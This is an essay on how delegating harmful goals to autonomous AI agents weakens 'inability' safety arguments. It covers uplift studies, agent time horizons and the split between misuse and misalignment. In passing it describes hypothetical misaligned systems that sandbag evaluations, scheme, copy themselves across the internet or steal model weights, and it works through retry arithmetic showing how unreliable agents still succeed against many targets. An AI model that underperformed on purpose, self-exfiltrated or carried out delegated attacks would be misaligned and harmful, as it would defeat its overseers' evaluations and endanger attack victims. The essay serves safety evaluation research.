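# Delegating Harmful Goals to Autonomous AI Agents: What It Does to Inability Arguments and to the Misuse–Misalignment Division

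## What it means to hand a harmful goal to an AI agent, and what an inability argument claims

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that acts in a computer environment: it can browse the web, run programs or send messages. A chatbot only returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An attacker with a chatbot might ask it to explain a software flaw or repair broken code, but must still choose the victim, order the steps, carry them out, and diagnose any failures. With an agent, the same attacker can name a target and an objective, provide accounts and computing power, and leave the agent to work unsupervised.

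In delegated misuse, a person gives an AI agent a harmful goal and the agent does most of the planning and acting. The operator is the person who sets the goal and supplies the agent's tools, accounts and computing power. AI developers often defend releasing a model with an inability argument, which claims that the model is too weak to do serious damage even if someone misuses it. They support this claim with tests, but a test suited to a chatbot may not measure what the model can do as an agent. For example, a model that correctly explains each step of an attack may still be unable to carry out the whole attack unattended.

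### Four degrees of human involvement

At the lowest degree of delegation, the AI system gives advice and the person does the rest. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law and the Challenge of AI-Mediated Civilian Cyber Operations*, describe a volunteer in the Russia–Ukraine war who has a language model draft an attack script, edits it and launches the attack from a personal computer. They care exactly how a person's act leads to the harm because, under the law of armed conflict, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. In this case, the volunteer supplies the target, the plan, the labour and the judgement.

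At the next degree of delegation, the person still holds the plan but gives the system single steps to carry out and checks the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI published in February 2026, described roughly this as the usual pattern in cyber operations: people gave strategic direction, split the operation into subtasks and stepped in after errors, while AI systems wrote code or identified targets.

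A supervised agent also proposes the steps and connects them. The person only sets the goal, vetoes actions, and helps when the agent gets stuck. Supervision can be close, as in a scenario from Saito and colleagues where a hacktivist reviews each proposed action before it runs. It can also be loose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one AI developer's November 2025 account of an attacker who automated 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion and kept people only for the critical decisions.

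A person who delegates a goal to an AI agent has very little to do after launch. In the last scenario of Saito and colleagues, the hacktivist configures a system of several cooperating agents, states an objective, starts the system and leaves it to run. Over hours or days, the system explores the target, chooses its methods and adapts to the defences. Saito and colleagues knew of no documented case of hacktivists in that war working this way, though they judged the technical barrier low. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues, 2026) gave a separate name to the most autonomous systems, those that can conduct multi-stage cyber campaigns on their own.

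A computer worm also does its damage long after its author has walked away, so one might think that nothing here is new. Saito and colleagues reject the comparison. A worm, like a landmine, executes decisions that a person fixed beforehand, and chance settles only whom it meets. An agent with a goal generates the decisions afterwards, from information that it has gathered itself. They propose to measure how much the person fixed at launch, on five levels:

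- the target, the method and every step;
- the target and a class of method;
- the target alone;
- a scope, within which the system picks its targets;
- an objective and nothing more.

The scale covers only the launch instructions, not the approval of individual actions while the system runs, so the closely supervised hacktivist sits at the third or fourth level despite approving every step. Their example of a delegated goal is placed at the fifth level, but it names the organisation to attack, which fits their wording of the fourth level better. Even an operator who delegates nearly everything will probably have chosen the victim.

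A capable agent need not run at the highest degree of autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a choice separate from capability. They rank it by the user's role, from least to most autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. (Their "operator" directs the whole workflow, nearly the opposite of the operator of a delegated attack, who hands the work to the agent.) A strong agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. So if someone approved every step of a recorded attack, we can't tell from the record whether the model needed that approval.

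### Misuse and misalignment

Safety researchers usually classify threats by who intends the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the clearest version of this classification. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work. The paper defines misuse as harm that the user intentionally instructs the AI system to cause, against the developer's intent, and misalignment as harm that the AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. The paper also includes mistakes, where the system causes harm without realising it, and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many parties with no single one at fault.

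That definition depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues read broadly. They count an AI system's behaviour as misaligned if the harm has an intrinsic cause, meaning a factor present in the system or its training. The system must be able in principle to predict this factor, even if it could not put it into words. They contrast this with a system that tells a joke about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral. Nobody told the system about the funeral, so the joke counts as a mistake rather than misalignment.

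Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because the remedies differ. Against misuse, a developer tries to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities through refusals, monitoring, restricted access and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which let anyone who obtains them run or alter it). Against misalignment, the developer tries to train a model with acceptable aims and, in case that fails, guards against the model as it would against an untrusted insider. Shah and colleagues say that the areas overlap and that many real scenarios will mix them. They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, and they expect that combining the remedies from each area will mostly be enough for such cases. Delegated misuse also mixes the two, but here a malicious user enlists the system,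 which then chooses the harmful acts. An agent that knowingly serves such a user arguably fits both definitions.

### Safety cases and the four ways to argue for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) list four components in *Safety cases for frontier AI*: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The reviewer presumes the system unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. In their sketch of a case for an AI model, the risk is unacceptable if the chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths reaches one in ten million per year. Critics complain that safety cases give false assurance,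 and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the arguments a developer could make for an AI system's safety into four types, which it illustrates with a robber and a diamond. An inability argument claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, just as an infant could not steal the diamond even from an open table. A control argument claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe given the restrictions around it, as when the robber is in jail. A trustworthiness argument claims that the system would not cause a catastrophe although it could, like someone who is free and able to take the diamond but is not the sort of person who steals. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the verdict of other AI systems that have earned credibility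 as advisers, much as one might trust a credible head of the security company who reports that the diamond is secure.

An inability argument appeals to developers because it does not depend on whether a filter works or whether someone finds a way around a refusal. It has to hold with every safeguard removed, even if the weights were public. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rest on inability arguments because companies were already testing for dangerous capabilities.

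### The inability argument, step by step

The work starts with a red team, a group of testers who play the adversary. They list the strategies by which users or AI systems could bring about an unacceptable outcome if nothing restrained them. Clymer and colleagues give three examples in a short table. In one, terrorists ask a chatbot for instructions for a biological weapon. In the other two, AI systems act alone, either surviving and copying themselves across the internet while accumulating money, or breaking into a developer's servers to take the weights of a more powerful misaligned system. None of the three is a delegated attack, which would combine a human motive like the terrorists' with unaided conduct like that of the self-copying system.

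Next the red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable stand-ins for the strategies. The example for the biological weapon is scoring above 50% on a set of related questions, and the example for the self-copying system is opening an account without help on an online marketplace for piecework. The argument is that any system able to carry out the strategy could also do the proxy task, so a system that cannot do the proxy task cannot carry out the strategy. Its premise is false if a system could carry out the strategy but still fail the proxy task. For instance, an AI system that earned its money some other way would not need the piecework account, so its failure to open one would show little.

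The developer then has to show that the system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those tasks. One success is enough to prove that a capability exists, but to prove that it is absent, the developer must rule out that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing out a capability is called elicitation, and it includes careful prompts, better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan, remember and act) as well as training. Weak elicitation is a practical problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside groups have reportedly used scaffolding to get more cyber capability from some models than pre-release tests had found. A more advanced model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

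The argument therefore also assumes that fine-tuning elicits the capabilities the model has. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues regarded training on human demonstrations as the gold standard. They thought failure after reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, was weaker evidence of inability, because that method does not directly encourage intelligent exploration. But training on demonstrations can also make a capable model look incapable. The model may be able to do the task in a way the demonstrations never show, the data may be too limited or too uniform, the optimisation may fail, or a sufficiently advanced model may resist the training. They admitted that nobody understood these conditions well.

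The result must also hold for as long as the model is deployed. Models change after release, through further training or better scaffolding from others. A developer can keep testing, but finding a new danger helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model, which is impossible once others have the weights. Alternatively, the developer can forecast these changes. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues builds in a buffer for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, plus additional training with over 10% of the original training compute, and calls for a new safety case once the buffer runs out.

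Last, the red team has to be a fair match for the real adversaries, which means asking who those adversaries are, what resources they have and how badly they want to cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues noted separately that AI systems might devise harmful strategies that no tester had considered, and suggested testing the systems' planning abilities to show that this was unlikely. They were considering AI systems' own strategies, but an operator who hands over a goal gets the agent's planning as well as its labour, so the suggestion seems to apply to human adversaries too.

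### Margin of safety and the "weak" rating

No red team finds the best scaffolding or plan, so Clymer and colleagues want a margin of safety, meaning a gap in difficulty between the hardest relevant task the system can do and the task that would be dangerous. In their illustration, the dangerous task is an autonomous cyberattack in the wild. Developers can measure the margin by testing component tasks and easier versions of the dangerous task. A pass-or-fail result on the dangerous task alone would not show how close the system came to succeeding.

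They rated inability arguments "strong" on the confidence such arguments can give, but "weak" on scalability. To score "moderate" on scalability, an argument would have to work for AI systems able to automate at least half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in at least one of the ten largest economies. Systems that capable would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities on the list, such as the ability to copy themselves across the internet at a profit, which would make the argument's premise false. An inability argument that is sound for one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

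An inability argument can also fail before a model is shown to have a dangerous capability, once the developer can no longer rule that capability out. This happened in 2025 with biological and chemical weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed the relevant threshold, although it had no definitive evidence of this. OpenAI took a similar precaution with two of its systems.

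### Measuring help and measuring autonomy

For misuse, developers most often try to bound uplift, the increase in what a given attacker can do when the model helps. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have some baseline, such as the internet alone. If 10% of novices complete a proxy task with the internet alone and 30% complete it with the model as well, the uplift for novices on that task is 20 percentage points. The same model might add almost nothing for experts, most of whom would succeed anyway, so an uplift figure means little unless one knows which group it describes.

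Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that some apply it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI and others only to help with harmful tasks, while OpenAI in 2024 used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next. The paper also reports that many capability thresholds refer to increasing human abilities, or to automating expert work, without specifying whether the human in the comparison already has AI assistance.

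Autonomy evidence comes from a different sort of test, with no human participant. It shows whether a model can finish long tasks, recover from its errors and keep going alone. A common summary is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than the model. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours finishes about half of the tasks that would take such a person two hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it must succeed more often. Researchers gathered this evidence largely out of worry about AI systems that act against human wishes, like the self-copying system in Clymer and colleagues' table. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributed the rarity of autonomous attacks to weaknesses such as losing track of the state of an operation or failing to recover from simple errors. These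 are weaknesses in autonomy, and they would hold back an agent with a malicious operator just as much.

Must a developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerously misused now also produce that evidence? If the same test results bear on both a hostile user and a hostile machine, is it still useful to divide threats into "misuse" and "misalignment"?

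## The view that misuse can be bounded by measuring help to a human attacker

On one view, the developer owes no extra evidence. Misuse requires a person who wants the harm, so a developer can bound the danger by measuring how much the model adds to what that person could do without it. If people with the model still can't mount a serious attack, it makes little difference how they divided the work with it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out this reasoning in detail for cyberattacks, as an inability argument with blanks for a developer's own test results.

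The template breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until a test result can support each directly. Some steps split a claim into parts, such as different kinds of attack. Others replace a claim about the world with a claim about a test, so that "this model is poor at finding software flaws" becomes "this model fails this set of exercises". Every step assumes either that the parts cover the whole claim or that the test is realistic. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are ways a step could be wrong, so a critic can name the exact step to reject.

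### From acceptable risk to a test score

The argument starts from the claim that the deployed system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A full safety case would also include claims about biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems, which the template leaves to separate arguments. The template therefore separates hostile users from hostile systems near the top of the argument, before it introduces any tests. Goemans and colleagues decline to put a number on "unacceptable", unlike Buhl and colleagues, who use a limit of one in ten million, because they think nobody can yet reliably tie test scores to a probability of harm.

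The next step divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Developers can list conventional attacks and test for them. Because nobody has thought of the novel ones yet, the template relies on monitoring after release, a written procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it, that monitoring may miss people running open models on their own machines, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

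For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining a threat actor, a harm vector (the kind of attack) and a target. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so the developer tests the "easiest", those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. A system that cannot enable these probably cannot enable harder ones.

Threat actors come in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical knowledge to a well-resourced state. The template's worked example compares the second tier, a "technical non-expert" such as a data analyst or engineer who knows little or nothing about security, with the third, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. The claim is that the model cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water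 systems. Both have a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks for the operation, so the tiers differ in knowledge but hardly at all in money or time. Comparing them is a reasonable way to measure how much a model teaches an attacker, but it doesn't account for the labour an agent also supplies.

The developer cannot test on real infrastructure, so it uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges as proxies, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The developer sets the scoring threshold based on how well people in each tier do without the model. Suppose (the figures are invented) that non-experts with an internet connection solve 10% of the challenges and apprentices solve 35%. If non-experts with the model solve 25%, the claim still holds even though their score has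 more than doubled, because the template defines "uplift" as reaching the equivalent of a higher tier.

The threshold is only as reliable as the human baseline, and volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers. Goemans and colleagues also worry that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model fails, and that adding up scores from separate tasks may miss what a system can do when it combines skills. The second problem matters a great deal for an attack with many dependent steps.

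The developer then chooses how to run the tests. In a fully automated evaluation, the model works on the challenges with scaffolding but no human help. In an automated evaluation with human oversight, someone may add hints or adjust the scaffolding, which can show how little outside help the model needs. In a human uplift experiment, people use the model through a conversational interface to complete the tasks.

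Finally, the developer must show that the tests brought out enough of the model's ability. Light effort may be enough for a case about unsophisticated attackers, but a case about sophisticated ones requires testing with the best known prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning until further work yields little improvement. A state might still have private training data that the evaluators lack, so Goemans and colleagues recommend setting thresholds low enough to leave room for error.

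Matching an evaluation's effort to the attacker's own skill is now a doubtful way to save work. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a study of one security novice, who used an existing open-source framework for building security agents. An attacker who can download good scaffolding doesn't need the skill to write it. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards and developer communities for improvements in scaffolding, and that advice should apply to the lowest tiers of attacker as much as to the highest.

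### Agents, autonomy and sandbagging in the template

Goemans and colleagues' template covers agents as well as chatbots. It includes automated agent tests specifically to address "indirect paths to harm". They point out that a technically skilled attacker could build an agent on top of the model, and that this agent might be more capable than the same attacker conversing with the model directly. They conclude that this scenario warrants its own evaluation.

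Yet in their conclusion they suggest that future research consider threats from AI systems "acting autonomously rather than merely assisting human threat actors", and describe such capabilities as "speculative at this stage". They add that expanding the framework beyond human uplift could prove valuable if these concerns become more pressing.

Goemans and colleagues treat sandbagging similarly. Their template includes a claim that the model did not underperform on purpose, with fine-tuning as evidence, but they regard the problem as "less relevant in a safety case that strictly addresses misuse concerns". They expected later safety cases to combine inability arguments with an evaluation of the model's alignment.

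Delegated misuse fits none of these passages neatly. A human threat actor supplies the motive, so the attack belongs in the cyber branch of the argument and the agent tests are relevant to it. But an AI system carries out the attack on its own, which Goemans and colleagues set aside as speculative. They could fix this without rebuilding the template. They note that evaluators can usually turn even a complex, multi-step exercise on a simulated network into a capture-the-flag challenge, so a developer could replace the separate exercises for finding and exploiting flaws with one long operation that starts from a goal. The misuse case would keep its structure but rely on evidence about the system's autonomy.

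The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a short companion to the paper, recommends the template only for systems with low enough capabilities. Confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the threshold, and the institute expected developers to need further arguments by then, for example about safeguards.

### From a skilled attacker to a misaligned model

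A more ambitious claim is that measurements of help to humans also cover AI systems that act against human wishes. Shah and colleagues argue that many inability arguments for misuse carry over to misalignment. For example, if a model is too weak at hacking to cause harm when a skilled human uses it, they infer that it probably cannot cause harm through hacking by itself either, even if it is misaligned. A developer could then reuse much of its misuse testing, adding checks for sandbagging and for the ability to scheme.

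Those additional checks concern abilities that a misaligned system would need to pursue a hidden aim. It would have to understand its own situation, see that gaining power or hiding its aims would be useful, and act subtly enough to avoid notice. A developer could argue that a model is safe because it lacks these abilities, and that argument would cover many kinds of harm at once. But Shah and colleagues expect models to acquire these abilities fairly early, so the argument won't work indefinitely. It also doesn't help against delegated misuse, because the operator supplies the harmful goal, and an agent far too unaware to scheme could still carry out an attack on instruction.

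The inference from the skilled human to the lone model depends on a premise that Shah and colleagues leave unstated:

*capability of human plus model ≥ capability of model alone*

Without this premise, the pair could fall short of the dangerous level while the model alone exceeded it. A simple argument for the premise is that the human can always give the model the whole task and then do nothing. The pair can therefore achieve anything the model can achieve alone, so the pair's best result cannot be worse.

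This argument works if the human in the test is allowed to hand the entire task to the model, with the same tools, running time and computing power it would have alone, and recognises when doing so is the best choice. But the argument is about the best the human and model could do together, whereas a study measures what its participants actually did.

The human's skill also matters. Shah and colleagues start from a skilled user, while Goemans and colleagues use a non-expert in their worked example. If non-experts with the model fail to reach the apprentice's level, the model may be weak, or they may have used it poorly, given it the wrong task or believed its mistakes. Their failure therefore cannot simply replace the skilled user's failure in Shah and colleagues' inference.

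### When a person makes the model less effective

Psychologists and management researchers have often tested whether people and AI systems work better together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

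The averages alone don't refute the premise, because the better performer was sometimes the human. Their earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found the same pattern. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations where the human was stronger, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was stronger. So the premise tends to hold when the user is better at the task than the model, and to fail when the model is better. This favours Shah and colleagues' choice of a skilled human over a novice, though the choice helps less as models improve.

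I would be a mistake to apply these figures to hacking directly.

The experiments differed widely in tasks, participants and measures. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, and Vaccaro and colleagues made only small checks of that work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the 2022–23 experiments in the earlier meta-analysis showed no overall effect.

A study closer to dangerous work found the same weakness. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone, but the models often scored higher by themselves than the novices using them. These novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and the study encouraged them to consult several leading models,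 whose answers they could in principle have copied. Zhang and colleagues infer that the participants were not getting the models' strongest contributions. A safety case that reported only the novices' scores would have understated the models' capabilities.

Practice may close some of this gap. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, raises the possibility that using LLMs effectively takes more prompting skill than its novice participants had after four hours of training. Attackers who work with agents every day will presumably acquire that skill, and they can copy from one another.

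For delegated misuse, the format of the test is a more basic problem. Goemans and colleagues define a human uplift experiment as one in which people interact with the model through conversation. Participants who can only converse with the model cannot delegate the task to it, so the simple argument for the premise does not apply. The obvious remedy is to give participants agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* did this with its novice and compared the novice's performance on five challenges with that of 29 entrants in the previous year's competition. This is the right kind of comparison, but it cannot show what novices with agents generally achieve, because it tested only one person, who was also learning over a project of almost a year.

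### Counting attacks as well as skill

Even a perfect measurement of one person's skill would leave out how many attacks that person can launch. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds its estimates from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In simplified form:

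*expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success*

The paper distinguishes "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance of success) from "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (the ability to attack larger and better defended victims). A test based on skill tiers mostly captures efficacy uplift and part of target uplift.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 attackers each make two attempts a year and succeed 5% of the time, for a total of ten successes. If each instead runs agents that together make 200 attempts a year and succeed 1% of the time, the total rises to 200, even though the agents are worse hackers than their operators. An evaluator who compared only success rates would report that the model had made the attackers less effective.

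The real increase would probably be smaller. Copies of one agent tend to fail for the same reasons, defenders learn from repeated attempts, and computing power costs money. A thousand minor intrusions are also not equivalent to one attack on a power grid, and it may be reasonable to leave them out of an inability argument about catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues recognized the gap and called for a framework that also covers larger-scale and more frequent attacks.

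### What human trials can and cannot rule out

Human trials are expensive and so tend to be small, which is a further weakness when a developer uses them to show that a danger is absent. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2024 trial with 30 experts found no significant uplift, and a 2025 laboratory study with eight participants found no evidence of uplift. The results of a pilot with five people in each group favoured the group with AI, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

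With groups of that size, a large effect can go undetected. If nobody succeeds without the model and three people out of five succeed with it, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p ≈ 0.17 on Fisher's exact test). Four out of five would have to succeed. That standard is meant to limit false alarms, but for an inability argument the more serious error is missing a danger. The developer should therefore report the largest uplift that the data cannot exclude, which in a study of ten people will be very large.

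Other flaws tend to make a model look less helpful than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that the comparison group may unintentionally get AI help from search engines, which now include it, or may use commercial AI tools after hours. Either would raise the baseline and shrink the measured difference. The standard also notes that incentives can change performance dramatically, and few volunteers will be as determined as a real attacker.

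*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends combining numerical results with observation of how people used the system, and argues that regulators and designers do not currently need a single unambiguous answer from these studies. That is sensible advice for research, but a release decision does need an answer, and the claims in Goemans and colleagues' template are either true or false. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that an inability case is less credible without reliable data on human uplift.

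### How industry guidance models attackers

By 2026 the large developers had stopped relying on human uplift alone, at least in their stated policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how members of this industry body, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, approach these risks. It advises developers to write out the steps of an attack in order, state the attacker's skills and resources, and find the bottlenecks where a model's help would matter most. It also advises them to update these threat models as attackers change their methods.

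According to the report, the firms' thresholds converge on two dangers. One is "non-expert uplift", where a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is "autonomous cyberattack", where an AI system conducts an entire attack without human intervention. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to uplift, Meta's refer to automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, and Anthropic's covers a model that can "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks. The guidance thus sets a separate threshold for autonomy, which Goemans and colleagues had left to future research.

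Measuring help to a human attacker models some attackers much better than others. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the firms' frameworks generally lack thresholds for highly skilled and well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the most harm. Shah and colleagues' inference is also most plausible for these groups, so a developer who tests only with novices lacks the evidence it starts from. The Forum's report leaves open how to treat cumulative uplift, where many novices each gain a little and together overwhelm the defenders. The firms also don't agree on how much help counts as "significant".

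Developers seem to rely very little on direct measurement of help to humans, at least for cyberattacks. The report lists controlled trials with human participants among its methods. But its appendix, a possibly incomplete list of more than forty public documents on cyber evaluation, marks only two as containing an uplift study, both from 2024. Most of the others used knowledge tests, capture-the-flag exercises or simulated networks. Agent tests also have gaps, since the exercises give the model an explicit objective and the simulated networks may have no defenders. Still, they come closer than a conversational trial to what some thresholds now describe. For instance, OpenAI's "Critical" level includes a model that can devise and execute new attack strategies against hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". A developer can test for that only by giving an agent such a goal and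 letting it work.

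## The view that delegation makes evidence about autonomy necessary

Developers who claim that a model is too weak for serious misuse have mostly measured what it adds to a person's skill, or how well it does on short exercises. On the opposing view, they must also show what the model can do when a person gives it a goal and leaves. No single work states the full argument, but a reconstruction from several runs as follows:

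1. An inability claim about misuse must cover the best strategy open to the attacker it describes.
2. Delegation is now one of the strategies open to attackers.
3. Whether a delegated attack succeeds depends mainly on what the agent can do without human help.
4. An inability claim about misuse therefore needs autonomy evidence.

A developer who relies on refusals, filters and monitoring can accept this argument and still release the model, because the argument concerns only inability claims.

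### The attacker's best strategy

An inability argument already requires a red team that is a fair match for the real attackers. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls such a team a "bounding adversary". Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the real terrorists, and each is probably more skilled.

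Even so, testing a hundred experts who only converse with the model does not show the most that someone could accomplish by setting up an agent and letting it run for a week.

The first premise need only require that an inability claim cover the strategies an attacker of the stated kind could plausibly find. Delegation is easy to find, since it is how ordinary customers use agents. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. If they are right, nobody can prove that a red team found the best strategy, but the argument doesn't need that proof. They also accept that evaluators can assess certain misuse risks with enough effort.

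### Who would choose to delegate

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that agency could make misuse of today's systems more severe, because agents can autonomously pursue dangerous goals that people give them. This supports the claim that attackers can delegate, but it doesn't show that they would do better by delegating than by supervising the agent.

For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security firms Wiz Research and Irregular ran three leading models of late 2025 as agents on ten practice targets. Given a specific target, the agents solved nine of the ten challenges. Given only the domain that hosted all the targets, they scattered their efforts, so they missed some of those nine and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The firms concluded that it worked best to have humans direct the work and AI carry it out, though they noted that later models had already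 become more autonomous.

Whether delegation works better than supervision depends on the attacker. A novice may have no useful direction to give. A skilled attacker may have plenty but only a few hours a day to give it, and might prefer fifty mediocre operations to one good one. Supervised attacks also depend on the agent's autonomy, because one person can oversee more operations when the agent works well for longer between interventions. So the second premise seems right for some attackers and wrong for others, and a developer has to specify which attackers its claim covers.

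### Why an unreliable agent can still be dangerous

Agents still fail often, which might seem to limit the danger. The post *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* argues that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being an issue. It also expresses doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

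That standard suits a user who has one job to do and pays for the mistakes. Someone who asks an agent to file a tax return has only one tax return. A criminal who would be happy with any of a hundred victims loses little from each failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then over *n* attempts:

*probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

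*expected number of successes = n × p*

If an agent succeeds against 5% of targets and its operator tries 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, and the expected number of successes is five. A legitimate business would not deploy an agent that fails 95% of the time.

The 99.4% depends heavily on the attempts being independent. At the opposite extreme, the agent has a 5% chance of knowing a method that works on every target and otherwise fails on all of them. The expected number of successes is still five, but the chance of at least one falls to 5%.

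Real agents fall somewhere in between. METR, a research organisation that measures AI agents on tasks of different lengths, publishes the results of repeated runs on the same task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of these results by Nguyen and Fithian, in which the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of runs. If the runs were independent, the expected figure would be about 60%. An agent's failures on a task therefore tend to repeat. Attempts on different targets should be closer to independent, because the targets have different weaknesses, but copies of one agent still share its blind spots.

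Both patterns appear in the tests by Wiz Research and Irregular. On three challenges, the agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs. Even at 30%, five independent runs would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Only one challenge went unsolved, and there is little reason to think that a few more runs would have helped. The firms measured cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success. At their figure of about $2 a run, a 30% success rate means roughly $7 per success, excluding the cost of building the agent and adapting it to a target.

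Retrying helps less when an attacker wants one particular victim, because the attacker can only retry on that victim and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The calculation with 100 targets therefore fits opportunistic crime better than the catastrophes that inability arguments usually concern, where suitable targets are few and well defended.

### How far retrying extends an agent's reach

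Evaluators usually report 50% or 80% time horizons, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. An attacker who accepts a 5% success rate can attempt tasks much longer than either horizon.

How much longer the 5% horizon is than the 50% horizon depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling a task's length then squares the probability of success. Under this model, the 5% horizon is about 4.3 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.5).

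Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which success falls off more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies, though agents do worse on short tasks than it implies. With the value Hamilton estimated for most agents, the 5% horizon is about 11 times the 50% horizon. An agent that finishes half of the tasks that take a person two hours would then finish about one in twenty of those that take a person 23 hours.

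That figure is uncertain because, as Ord points out, a different curve fits the data about equally well, and the two curves differ considerably on very short and very long tasks. Still, the part of the curve where success rates are low matters most to an attacker with many targets, and the usual figures don't describe it.

### Long operations and human correction

Unreliability hurts the attacker most in long operations. Suppose an operation has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and the steps fail independently. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the operation with probability 0.95³², or about 19%.

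If the operator checks in from time to time and repairs half of the errors that would have ended the operation, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole operation about 44% of the time. This modest help more than doubles the success rate. An agent that repaired half of these errors itself would get the same improvement, which is why tests of error recovery matter so much for delegation.

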